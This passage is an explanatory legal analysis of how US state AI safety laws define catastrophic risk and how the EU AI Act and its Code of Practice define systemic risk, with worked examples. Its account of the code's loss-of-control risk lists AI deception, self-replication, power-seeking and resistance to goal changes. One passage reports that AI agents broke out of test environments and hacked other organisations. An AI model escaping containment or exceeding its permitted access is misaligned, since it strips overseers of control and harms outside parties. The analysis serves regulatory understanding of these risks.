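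The new phrase also gives a developer more ways to argue that an incident does not count. The word "no" applies to oversight, intervention and supervision, so any one of them, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the provision. New York's original act mentioned only intervention. A criminal who watched an attack closely without stepping in would not have intervened, but he might well have supervised it, which could exclude the attack under the new phrase.

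A court could also decide that human oversight is meaningful only if it might protect people. In discussions of AI safety, "human oversight" usually means a check on what a system does, and a gang that watches to make sure hospitals stay offline does not provide one. This reading would bring the malware attack closer to the definition and would fit SB 53's instruction to courts to interpret the act liberally. Its weakness is that "intervention" and "supervision" are neutral words that apply to someone directing a theft as well as to a safety inspector.

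The control approach seems the most likely to prevail, but it should not count the instruction that starts an attack as human control. "Oversight", "intervention" and "supervision" all describe involvement while something is under way. If the gang gave its order and then left the agent alone for four days, the agent would have acted without any of them. Almost every agent begins with a human request, so if the request counted, the provision would cover little beyond models that attack on their own initiative.

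The gap for human-directed attacks is also smaller than the malware example suggests, because the definition concerns risks, which a developer has to assess before it knows who will use the model. If a model can disable a city's hospitals by itself, some users may let it, and the developer cannot dismiss that risk just because other users would supervise the model closely. The gap is widest for a model that makes a skilled hacker much more effective but cannot complete an attack alone.

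After an attack, however, whether the harm came from a catastrophic risk that materialised depends on the facts of that attack. A developer could therefore have to assess the risk of an autonomous attack on hospitals, yet have no duty to report a real attack on hospitals as a materialised catastrophic risk if the attackers stayed involved.

### How likely the harm must be, and how much the model must contribute

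A risk with a listed cause and a large enough harm counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is also "foreseeable and material". A risk is foreseeable if a developer could reasonably anticipate it, whether or not anyone has suffered the harm before. For example, if tests show that a model can correct errors in a nerve agent synthesis, misuse by terrorists is foreseeable even though no terrorist has yet used the model. A risk that depends on a technique nobody has thought of may not be foreseeable when the model is released, but it becomes foreseeable once someone publishes the technique.

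"Material" is harder to apply. It could mean that the risk is reasonably likely, or important enough for a sensible person to take into account. Securities law uses the word in the second sense. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain future event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

The choice matters a great deal for rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that kills 60 amounts to 6. A court that looked only at probability might disregard the epidemic and count the attack, whereas under the securities-law approach in *Basic* it would give the epidemic more weight. That approach suits the acts better because they deal with catastrophes, which are usually unlikely, but they don't require a court to adopt it.

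The test under New York's original act was instead whether a risk of critical harm was "unreasonable". *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the state could have acted against a company with inadequate safeguards before anyone was hurt. Whether a risk is unreasonable normally depends partly on the benefits of taking it and the cost of reducing it, so a company could have argued that a small risk from a very useful model was reasonable. A model's usefulness does not make its risk immaterial, so under the current text the company would still have to assess it.

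The tests of causation differ too. Critical harm had to be "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's use, storage or release of a model. Under the current definition, the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

To enable something usually means to make it possible, while a contribution can be one of several causes. Suppose a chemist in a terrorist group could have made a nerve agent in a year without help, and a model's advice cuts that to two months. The developer could argue that the model enabled nothing, because the chemist already had the ability. It would struggle to deny that the model contributed, particularly if the police would have found the group in the ten months saved.

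"Materially" must still exclude trivial contributions. Translating a shipping label for the chemist, for example, would not be enough. California's courts apply a related test in injury cases, where a cause must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a case about asbestos and cancer, the state's Supreme Court described this test as fairly easy to meet, excluding only negligible or theoretical contributions. A court could read "materially contribute" in a similar way, though SB 53 does not refer to the injury cases.

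The word "development" also widens the definition. An earlier version of the New York bill covered the "creation" of a model, but lawmakers removed that word before passing the bill, leaving use, storage and release. Under the current text, harm during training can count without anyone having to show that the developer was "using" the model.

### The three exclusions

All three acts exclude certain risks that otherwise meet the definition. California added at least two of these exclusions, on public information and federal activity, in response to the bill's opponents, according to the committee's September analysis.

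#### Information available elsewhere

The acts exclude risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already find it in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model might explain that sarin blocks an enzyme that nerves need to stop signalling to muscles. Pharmacology textbooks already explain this, so the developer does not have to treat the answer as a source of catastrophic risk, even if someone who reads it later poisons people.

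The difficult cases involve public facts scattered across many sources. A model might combine a reaction from a 1950s patent, a purification method from a journal and a safety precaution from a supplier's manual into one working procedure. The better reading is that this procedure was not already available, although a developer could argue that every part of it was. The exclusion requires a "substantially similar form", and separate documents are not similar to a set of instructions. The committee's contrast between a search engine that finds sources and a model that combines them supports this reading.

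Evidence about a model's dangers often leaves this question open. The committee describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students spent an hour using chatbots to research how to make a biological weapon. The chatbots helped them identify four potential pandemic pathogens and produced detailed protocols. To apply the exclusion, a developer would also need to know what similar students could find in an hour with a search engine and a library, but the committee's account doesn't include that comparison.

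The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from excusing its model on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same information. If five rival chatbots all give the same advice on growing a pathogen, none of the developers can cite the other four as public sources. This protection could weaken over time, because once somebody posts a chatbot's answer on an open website, the website is arguably a public source that is not a foundation model.

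The exclusion applies only to information. If a model breaks into a water company on its own using a publicly documented software flaw, the exclusion does not apply, because the risk comes from what the model does.

#### Lawful federal activity

The second exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military used a frontier model in a lawful operation to disable an enemy's power grid, the developer would not have to count the expected damage as a catastrophic risk, even if the model carried out the attack without supervision and the damage exceeded $1 billion. Without the exclusion, state law might have required a company to describe military work in its risk assessments.

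The exclusion does not cover foreign governments, the states, or unlawful federal activity. It is unclear whether it covers contractors, because the acts do not mention them. A private company that runs a model for the military under a federal contract could argue that its work is the government's activity. The exclusion also removes only the risk from the government's own conduct, so the developer must still assess whether a criminal could use the same model to disable a power grid.

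#### Harm in combination with other software

The last exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose criminals buy ransomware that locks a shipping company's computers and connect a frontier model to it only to translate their messages to the victim. The attack causes $1.5 billion in damage, but the ransomware would have done the same damage without the translations.

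This exclusion may not change any results, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. However, the main definition concerns the contribution of the developer's activities, while the exclusion concerns that of the model. A developer could therefore rely on the exclusion if its deployment of a product materially contributed to the harm but the model inside the product did not, for example if attackers entered a customer's network through a flaw in the installation program.

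The exclusion should not help a developer whose agent causes harm by using other programs. Agents normally work through tools such as web browsers, password crackers and network scanners. If an agent decides to scan a bank's network, picks the weakest server and runs a separate program to break into it, the agent's choices contribute materially to the break-in even though the other program carries it out.

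## The EU definition of systemic risk, clause by clause

Unlike the US state laws, the EU's definition of systemic risk has no list of causes. So a model whose drug-dose errors killed 80 patients would fall outside the state laws but could, in principle, pose a systemic risk under the EU definition.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act instead sets conditions that a risk of any kind must meet to count as systemic. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their harm to certain public interests. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that turn a model into products and put them to use.

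The act also defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. SB 53 leaves the courts to decide whether severity can make up for a low probability.

### Risks specific to the most capable models

The words "specific to" narrow the definition more than any others. Without them, it would cover almost any large-scale harm that a popular chatbot could cause. Article 3(64) ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, so a danger that ordinary models pose to the same degree is apparently not a systemic risk, however serious it is.

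Whether biased output counts as a systemic risk depends on how these two words are read. A frontier model that ranks job applicants may consistently place one ethnic group below the rest, but so may older and smaller models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets out three ways to read the clause, which lead to different answers.

A lawyer could read "specific to" as requiring a kind of risk that exists only in the most advanced models. That reading would exclude bias. It would also exclude assistance with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because older models can provide some of that too. The definition would then cover very little.

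A more moderate reading compares levels of risk. Suppose an older model wrongly places members of the group lower in 4 percent of comparisons, and a frontier model does so in 12 percent. The frontier model's risk is three times as high, which would probably make it specific. If both models did so in 4 percent, the risk would not be specific under this reading, even if the frontier model unfairly rejected hundreds of thousands of people.

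The broadest reading requires only that the risk come from a capability the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Bias in ranking applicants would count, because ranking them depends on reading and writing text, which every frontier model can do.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the comparison of levels better describes the current law. The act identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmark results and training computation, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation qualified. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are based on the same assumption. Comparing levels also fits the act's definition of risk. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, further supports this reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach.

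If levels matter, the answer for bias depends on mixed evidence. In the studies that Hacker and colleagues review, training larger models with human or AI feedback reduced some explicit bias, but implicit bias grew with model size in the Llama and GPT families. Most of this research dates from 2022 to 2024, so it tested models far less capable than today's.

They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk anyway, mainly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. Wide use is a weak reason, because a cheap older model can have just as many users and the definition deals with reach in a separate clause. Trust is a better reason, because people give more capable models more responsibility. An employer might let a frontier model read 10,000 applications, hold the first interviews and reject most candidates with nobody checking, because the model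 does the work well. Few employers would have given that job to a model from 2022. At the same rate of bias, the frontier model therefore does more harm, and the extra harm comes from its capabilities.

Factual errors are harder to fit into the definition, because better models usually make fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study of chatbots' references for systematic reviews, in which the error rate was 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. The developer of the drug-dose model could say that the risk is not specific to its model's capabilities, because an older model would have made even more mistakes. A regulator could answer that the risk does depend on those capabilities, because no hospital would have let the older model set doses.

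The legislators clearly expected the definition to cover some bias. Recital 110 mentions discriminatory content and harmful bias, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of a systemic risk. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot override an article, so these examples do not make every biased model a systemic risk, but they do count against reading the definition to exclude bias entirely.

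The standard for "most advanced" also changes over time. The same FAQ refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so a model can stop counting as having high-impact capabilities when competitors release better models, even if its users and faults stay the same. In a September 2025 draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues argued for a mostly fixed standard, such as the state of the art when the act entered into force in August 2024, but acknowledged that the Commission's guidelines reject this view. An ageing model above the computing threshold is still classified as posing systemic risk until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

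### A significant impact on the Union market

A risk can affect the EU market through the models' reach, which roughly means how many people and businesses use them, or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on the interests that the definition protects. The harm need not have happened yet, but a provider does not have to consider dangers nobody could reasonably anticipate.

This clause leaves out harm that stays outside the EU. If a model gave dangerous advice about a medicine sold only in Brazil, the resulting deaths would not affect the EU market unless the same fault also threatened people in the EU.

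The clause is less clear about harms that are not mainly economic. If a model produced false stories that changed the result of a national election, a narrow reading would count only the commercial effects, so the damage to democracy would not be enough by itself. This reading fits the act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the legal rights that govern it. The text gives this reading some support because it describes a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, which implies that harm to rights can affect the market. However, market impact is still a separate condition.

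Bias in hiring meets the condition fairly easily, since it keeps qualified people out of jobs. The election example might meet it too, because a change of government can affect a whole economy. The narrow reading would matter most for harms to dignity or privacy that cause little financial loss.

### The five protected interests

The definition names public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. "Society as a whole" could include almost anything, so the list excludes very little. Fundamental rights alone make the definition much broader than the American ones, because they include privacy, freedom of expression and protection from discrimination.

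The list omits property and the environment, although the act's definition of a serious incident includes both. The state laws set a separate threshold for property, but under the EU definition the theft of €2 billion from a bank would have to qualify in another way, perhaps as a threat to public security or to the right to property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental damage still qualifies because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. But that consumption depends on a model's size and how much people run it, so it is hard to describe as a risk of the model's capabilities.

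Recital 110 gives the legislators' own examples and makes clear that the list is not complete:

- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious harm to public health and safety
- harm to democratic processes and to public or economic security
- the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content

The recital also lists dangers that international work on AI had already identified. These include easier access to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, disinformation and harm to privacy.

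The definition has no numerical threshold, but the recital gives a rough idea of scale with the example of an event that starts a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". "Up to" makes a whole city the upper end of that example, so smaller events can also count. The recital also lists a model's reliability among the factors that influence systemic risk, which supports counting accidents, such as the drug-dose errors, as well as deliberate misuse.

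### Propagation along the value chain

The clearest example of a risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain" is a fault that passes from a model into the products other companies build on it. If 300 software firms build recruitment tools on one biased model, all 300 products may inherit the bias. A fault that a single hospital introduces when adapting a model for its own use fits the phrase less easily, because it stays in that hospital.

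Biological weapons fit the wording less well. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, the disease spreads from person to person, not from company to company. Since the recital lists such weapons, the clause must have a wider meaning. The most natural explanation is that the dangerous capability spreads with the model, including into every product built on it. On that view, almost any serious danger in a widely available model meets the condition.

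According to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a model would rarely use close to that much.

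*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the act leaves a gap because it recognises systemic risk in models, while people are harmed by finished products. Those products can escape close oversight unless they fall into one of the act's separate high-risk categories, which cover recruitment tools but often not general-purpose chatbots that give medical or political advice.

### Classifying a model and assessing its risks

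The duties come from other articles, not from the definition itself. Article 51 determines which models are subject to the extra rules, and Article 55 requires the providers of those models to assess systemic risks.

Besides the presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which Hacker and colleagues summarise:

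- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training computation
- the types of input and output, such as text and speech
- benchmark results, capabilities and autonomy
- reach among businesses, which the annex presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of end users

The computing presumption applies even if nobody has identified a particular danger. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the duties start at once. The company can contest the classification by showing, for example, that its training was inefficient and that the model performs far below the leading models.

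Good safeguards are not normally a reason to lift the classification. The European Commission holds that a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level. Hacker and colleagues differ slightly, suggesting that an advanced model might not pose systemic risk if its guardrails are near-perfect. The Commission's view is safer, because users can defeat safeguards and anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to remove them.

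Once Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk, Article 55 gives its provider four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack and theft.

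The definition mainly affects the second duty, because it determines which dangers the provider must examine. The classification of the model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations does not depend on bias, but its provider must then consider whether bias is one of the model's systemic risks. The provider of a much more biased model trained with 10^24 operations has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model.

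*Recital 111* treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact through reach as alternatives, but Article 3(65) requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose the European Commission designates an older model as one with systemic risk because 20,000 European businesses use it. The provider could reply that the model has no high-impact capabilities and therefore no systemic risks to assess. The wording of the definition supports this argument, but a court would probably reject it because it would make designation based on reach pointless.

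### The dispute over vague wording

Providers are the first to interpret these clauses for their own models. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and repetitive. He asks whether companies will exploit the ambiguity, for instance by accepting that a risk is serious but denying that it is systemic.

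The repetition of "impact" is less of a problem than it looks, because "high-impact" is a defined term for how capable a model is compared with others, while "significant impact" concerns the risk's effect on the market. Karathanasis's concern is stronger for the word "significant", which the act never defines. Carey goes further and argues that the act uses systemic risk as a substitute for knowledge that regulators do not yet have, leaving companies to decide what the term covers. The Commission can challenge their decisions, but no formal case has yet tested the definition.

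The vagueness is easier to manage because few companies are involved, so the AI Office can discuss individual risks with them. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter understood these rules to be meant for about 5 to 15 providers, and the European Commission's FAQ refers to "a handful of companies". The small number is a good reason to read the classification rules narrowly, but it does not show that legislators wanted those companies to assess only a few kinds of risk.

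### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The EU already used the term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, but with a different meaning. The DSA lists systemic risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess, but does not define the term.

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
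| Risks covered | Any risk that meets the conditions in Article 3(65) | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and wellbeing |
| Discrimination | Only if specific to high-impact capabilities | Named in the law |
| Impact on the EU market | Required | Not required |
| How the risk spreads | From a model to the products built on it | Among a platform's users |

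If a social network with 60 million European users shows better-paid job advertisements mainly to men, the DSA requires it to assess that discrimination, whether a frontier model or a simple formula causes it. Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA's approach for this reason. But the DSA applies only to platforms and search engines, so it would not cover a model that employers use directly to rank applicants.

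The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) can both apply when a company builds a model into a large platform. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a platform's work under the DSA also satisfies the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the platform assesses the model and its distribution system together. Their example is the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X, where users could spread them immediately.

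### What the 2026 amendments and guidelines changed

The AI Omnibus of July 2026 appears not to have changed the definition of systemic risk or the classification rules. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the changes to the act's definitions concern safety components and company size. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments do not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

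The Commission's guidelines have not changed the provisions either, because guidelines can only interpret the act. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the guidelines up to the summer of 2026 and includes only one set on general-purpose models. That set, from July 2025, favours the narrower reading of high-impact capabilities.

The Omnibus changed how the EU deals with one harm that the definition handles badly. Image models well behind the frontier can produce fake nude pictures of real people, so it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans AI systems intended to make such images without consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material if they lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies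 however capable the underlying model is, so it addresses the harm without widening the definition of systemic risk.

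## How the EU code of practice turns the definition into a list of risks

Article 3(65) gives providers conditions to apply but does not name the dangers they must test for. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess. Each signatory must also search for other systemic risks that its model might pose, and the result depends heavily on the company's judgment.

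### What signing the code changes

Signing the code is voluntary and adds no legal duties to those in the act, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets them. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, which makes the process more predictable for them. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the official text of the chapter, states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the act.

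A company that does not sign the code, such as Meta, has no duty to use its list of four risks, but must still show by other means that it complies with the act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's, so the list probably influences what the Commission expects of non-signatories. If Meta left out loss of control, it would have to explain why this is not a systemic risk of its own models when its main competitors assess it for theirs.

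### The four specified systemic risks

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the four risks as follows:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the harm they could do.
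- Loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible origins include deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model creating or improving AI models on its own.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they could do, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
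- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by aiming persuasion, deception or personalised messages at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

None of these definitions sets a threshold in casualties or money, and the first three are broader than their American counterparts. The CBRN risk covers accidents and the acquisition of weapons, so it includes help with stealing a finished weapon from a depot, which the state laws cover less clearly. Because the cyber risk concerns enabling an attack, it covers a model that writes malware for a gang planning to disable hospitals, even if gang members direct every step. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model, whether or not the model evades anyone.

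Harmful manipulation has no equivalent in the state laws, although theft by false pretense overlaps with it. The words "strategic" and "targeting" in the code's definition limit it to deliberate influence. If a chatbot mistakenly invents a story about a candidate and millions of voters read it, the case fits this definition poorly, and the provider would have to consider it in the open search instead.

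The code treats all four risks as systemic from the start, so a signatory must assess each one. It cannot skip biological weapons, for example, by arguing that older models already gave some of the same help. The depth of the assessment can still vary. A company whose model performs badly in biology could justify a lighter assessment than one whose model outperforms trained virologists.

### How the open search works

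The search for other risks has three steps. The signatory first compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. Its starting point is Appendix 1.1, which repeats the five protected interests in Article 3(65) and adds examples that signatories must draw on:

- major accidents, and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure
- public mental health, the environment and the welfare of animals and other non-humans
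- freedom of expression, non-discrimination and privacy
- economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent

When compiling the list, the signatory must consider general research, evidence about its own and similar models, past incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the act's scientific panel.

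The signatory then analyses each candidate risk's characteristics, using Appendix 1.2, and its possible sources, using Appendix 1.3. Appendix 1.2 calls three characteristics "essential", all taken from the legal definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread across the value chain. Six more count towards classing a risk as systemic but are not required: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

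In the last step, the signatory decides which candidates are systemic risks of its model. It must carry out the whole process before it puts a model on the market, and again if later events seriously undermine the assessment. It must normally repeat the process at least every six months for its most capable models. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, also expects signatories to carry out the process before a large training run, but the chapter requires only lighter tests at chosen points during training.

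### Large-scale discrimination as a candidate

Suppose a signatory is about to release a frontier model that many firms will use to build recruitment software. Discrimination easily qualifies for the first list, because Appendix 1.1 names non-discrimination as an example. The signatory might find studies of bias in hiring, complaints about its previous model and tests showing that the new model ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower.

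In the second step, market impact and spread across the value chain are fairly easy to establish. Appendix 1.3 lists "discriminatory bias" and the number of business users among the possible sources of systemic risk, so the drafters clearly expected signatories to examine this kind of harm.

Whether a signatory includes discrimination therefore depends on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A signatory that compares levels of risk could include it if the new model does more harm than older ones. Under a stricter reading of "specific", the signatory could exclude it because biased ranking is an old problem.

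The structure of Appendix 1.2 gives the strict reading some support. It lists a risk's growth with a model's capabilities only among the six optional characteristics, which suggests that the essential one requires something more. The chapter's glossary weakens this argument by giving the act's own definitions priority over any competing interpretation. Recital 110 of the act also mentions harmful bias. Including discrimination seems the better decision in this example, but a company could leave it out without plainly breaking the code.

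### Concentration of power as a candidate

The chapter does not define "concentration of power". A plausible case is a governing party using a frontier model to read the messages of 10 million citizens, identify the organisers of protests and draft orders against them. This work once required thousands of officials, some of whom might have refused or told a journalist. With the model, a few dozen loyal people could do it.

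This candidate also easily qualifies for the first list, and it meets the specificity requirement better than discrimination does. An older model could sort messages by keyword, but the danger comes from a model good enough to replace skilled staff. Several of the optional characteristics also apply, because the harm would be hard to reverse and a very small group could cause it.

The other two essential characteristics are harder to establish. Concentration of power does mainly political damage, so a company that interprets market impact narrowly could say that the effect on the EU market is too indirect. The harm could also come from a single customer, without spreading through a chain of products. CBRN weapons raise the same difficulty, but the code already classifies the risk from them as systemic. For concentration of power, the signatory itself has to accept that a dangerous capability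 can spread with the model.

The difficulty is greatest when the provider itself gains power. A company might use an unreleased model to outcompete whole industries or to influence the officials who regulate it. If no other company has access to the model, it is hard to say that the risk spreads across a value chain. The provider would also be assessing a risk that it stood to benefit from.

### What limits the signatory's judgment

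The code places some limits on these decisions. Where the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories agree to interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm. They also recognise the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess fully, so a company could not properly dismiss concentration of power just because nobody has measured it yet. Signatories also agree to consider where current trends in development and adoption lead.

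Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a report that describes how it searched for risks and justifies its findings. The chapter does not expressly require signatories to give a reason for each candidate risk they rejected. But they must keep track of their key decisions and provide that information on request, so the AI Office can ask why a signatory left out discrimination.

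The public may not be able to check which risks a company considered. Signatories have to publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. If a summary doesn't mention discrimination, readers cannot tell whether the company decided it was not a systemic risk or never considered it.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

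If the signatory rejects a candidate risk, the code requires no further work on it until the next assessment. If the signatory identifies the risk as systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen. In the recruitment example, a scenario might describe 300 software firms building on the model and thousands of employers rejecting the lowest-ranked applicants without reading their applications.

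The signatory then gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out the steps that would lead to harm, and estimates its probability and severity. It also monitors the model after release. To test for bias in hiring, it could give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the ranking changes. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of losses in euros.

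Under Commitment 4, signatories decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. They normally do this by defining "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger described by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) gave the example of a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Signatories set their own tiers and must justify them, so two companies can accept different levels of the same risk.

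A signatory may proceed with a model only if each identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. In the recruitment example, the signatory might retrain the model and prohibit customers from using it to reject applicants automatically until new tests show less bias.

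### Whether other risks face the same criteria

Risks found through the open search go through the same analysis as the specified four, and an unacceptable result has the same consequences. Only the form of the acceptance criteria can differ. Commitment 4 always requires tiers for the specified four, but a signatory may use "other appropriate" criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

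Discrimination shows why the drafters allowed criteria other than tiers. A tier has to describe a capability, but bias is a tendency in how a model behaves. A more suitable criterion might be that changing an applicant's name alters the model's ranking in no more than 1 percent of comparisons.

The alternative is also looser, because only tiers need measurable criteria. A company could write that discrimination is acceptable when "appropriate safeguards are in place", and the AI Office would have to argue that this criterion was inadequate. Signatories must also estimate when their models will pass the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached, but only for risks that have tiers, so the company would not have to make this estimate for discrimination.

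The final text is nevertheless stricter than the third draft, which made tiers optional for every risk outside the main list. A signatory now has to use tiers unless they do not suit the risk.

### How the list changed between drafts

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. Over the next eight months, the drafters removed the separate entries for both.

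| Draft | Risks on the main list | Large-scale discrimination | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | Six | On the main list | On the main list |
| Second, 19 December 2024 | Five | On the main list, excluding intentional misuse | Part of "loss of human oversight" |
| Third, March 2025 | Four | Listed for "potential consideration" | Part of loss of control |
| Final, 10 July 2025 | Four | An example in the open search | A possible source of loss of control |

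The first draft treated faster AI development as a danger in itself because it could lead to unpredictable new models. The final text treats automated AI research mainly as a way for humans to lose control, which changes what signatories must assess. If a company's models double the speed of its research while its staff remain firmly in charge, the specified risk of loss of control fits less well, and the company would have to consider any wider danger in its open search for other risks.

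The drafters also removed the third draft's express mention of large-scale fraud from the final description of harmful manipulation. A model that deceives 100,000 people out of their savings still seems to fit that description, because it uses deception against a large population.

In a note in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the code. Systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the code, so the office suggested that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines. The final code kept the list.

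### Who wanted a different list

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, objected to the balance of risks in the first draft. *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments, called CBRN risks remote and loss of control speculative, and pointed out that automated research is not a harm in itself. The company wanted more attention to harm from careless deployment, such as a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code. It also suspected that the list followed the existing safety policies of a few large developers, which would put smaller companies and outside groups at a disadvantage.

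The second draft gives that suspicion some support. One of its considerations for choosing risks was whether providers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. This favours risks that the largest companies already study. The objection to loss of control has become much weaker since 2024, because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The point about careless deployment still applies, because the final text leaves major accidents to the open search.

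The third draft, published in March 2025, caused a sharper dispute by removing discrimination from the main list. Eight of the AI Act's negotiators complained to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). They argued that a code could not narrow a law that legislators had agreed on, and that the draft confused the test for classifying a model with the question of which risks its provider must then assess.

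The letter somewhat overstated the change. The third draft still required signatories to assess any other reasonably foreseeable systemic risk that was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the drafters invited the criticism by describing these as risks that providers "may choose to assess". The letter also treats all risks from a classified model as systemic without addressing the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(65), which weakens its legal argument.

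The digital rights organisation CDT criticised that condition in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that a powerful model can greatly amplify an old harm through its scale, even if the harm does not come from a new capability. CDT added that some discrimination does grow with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

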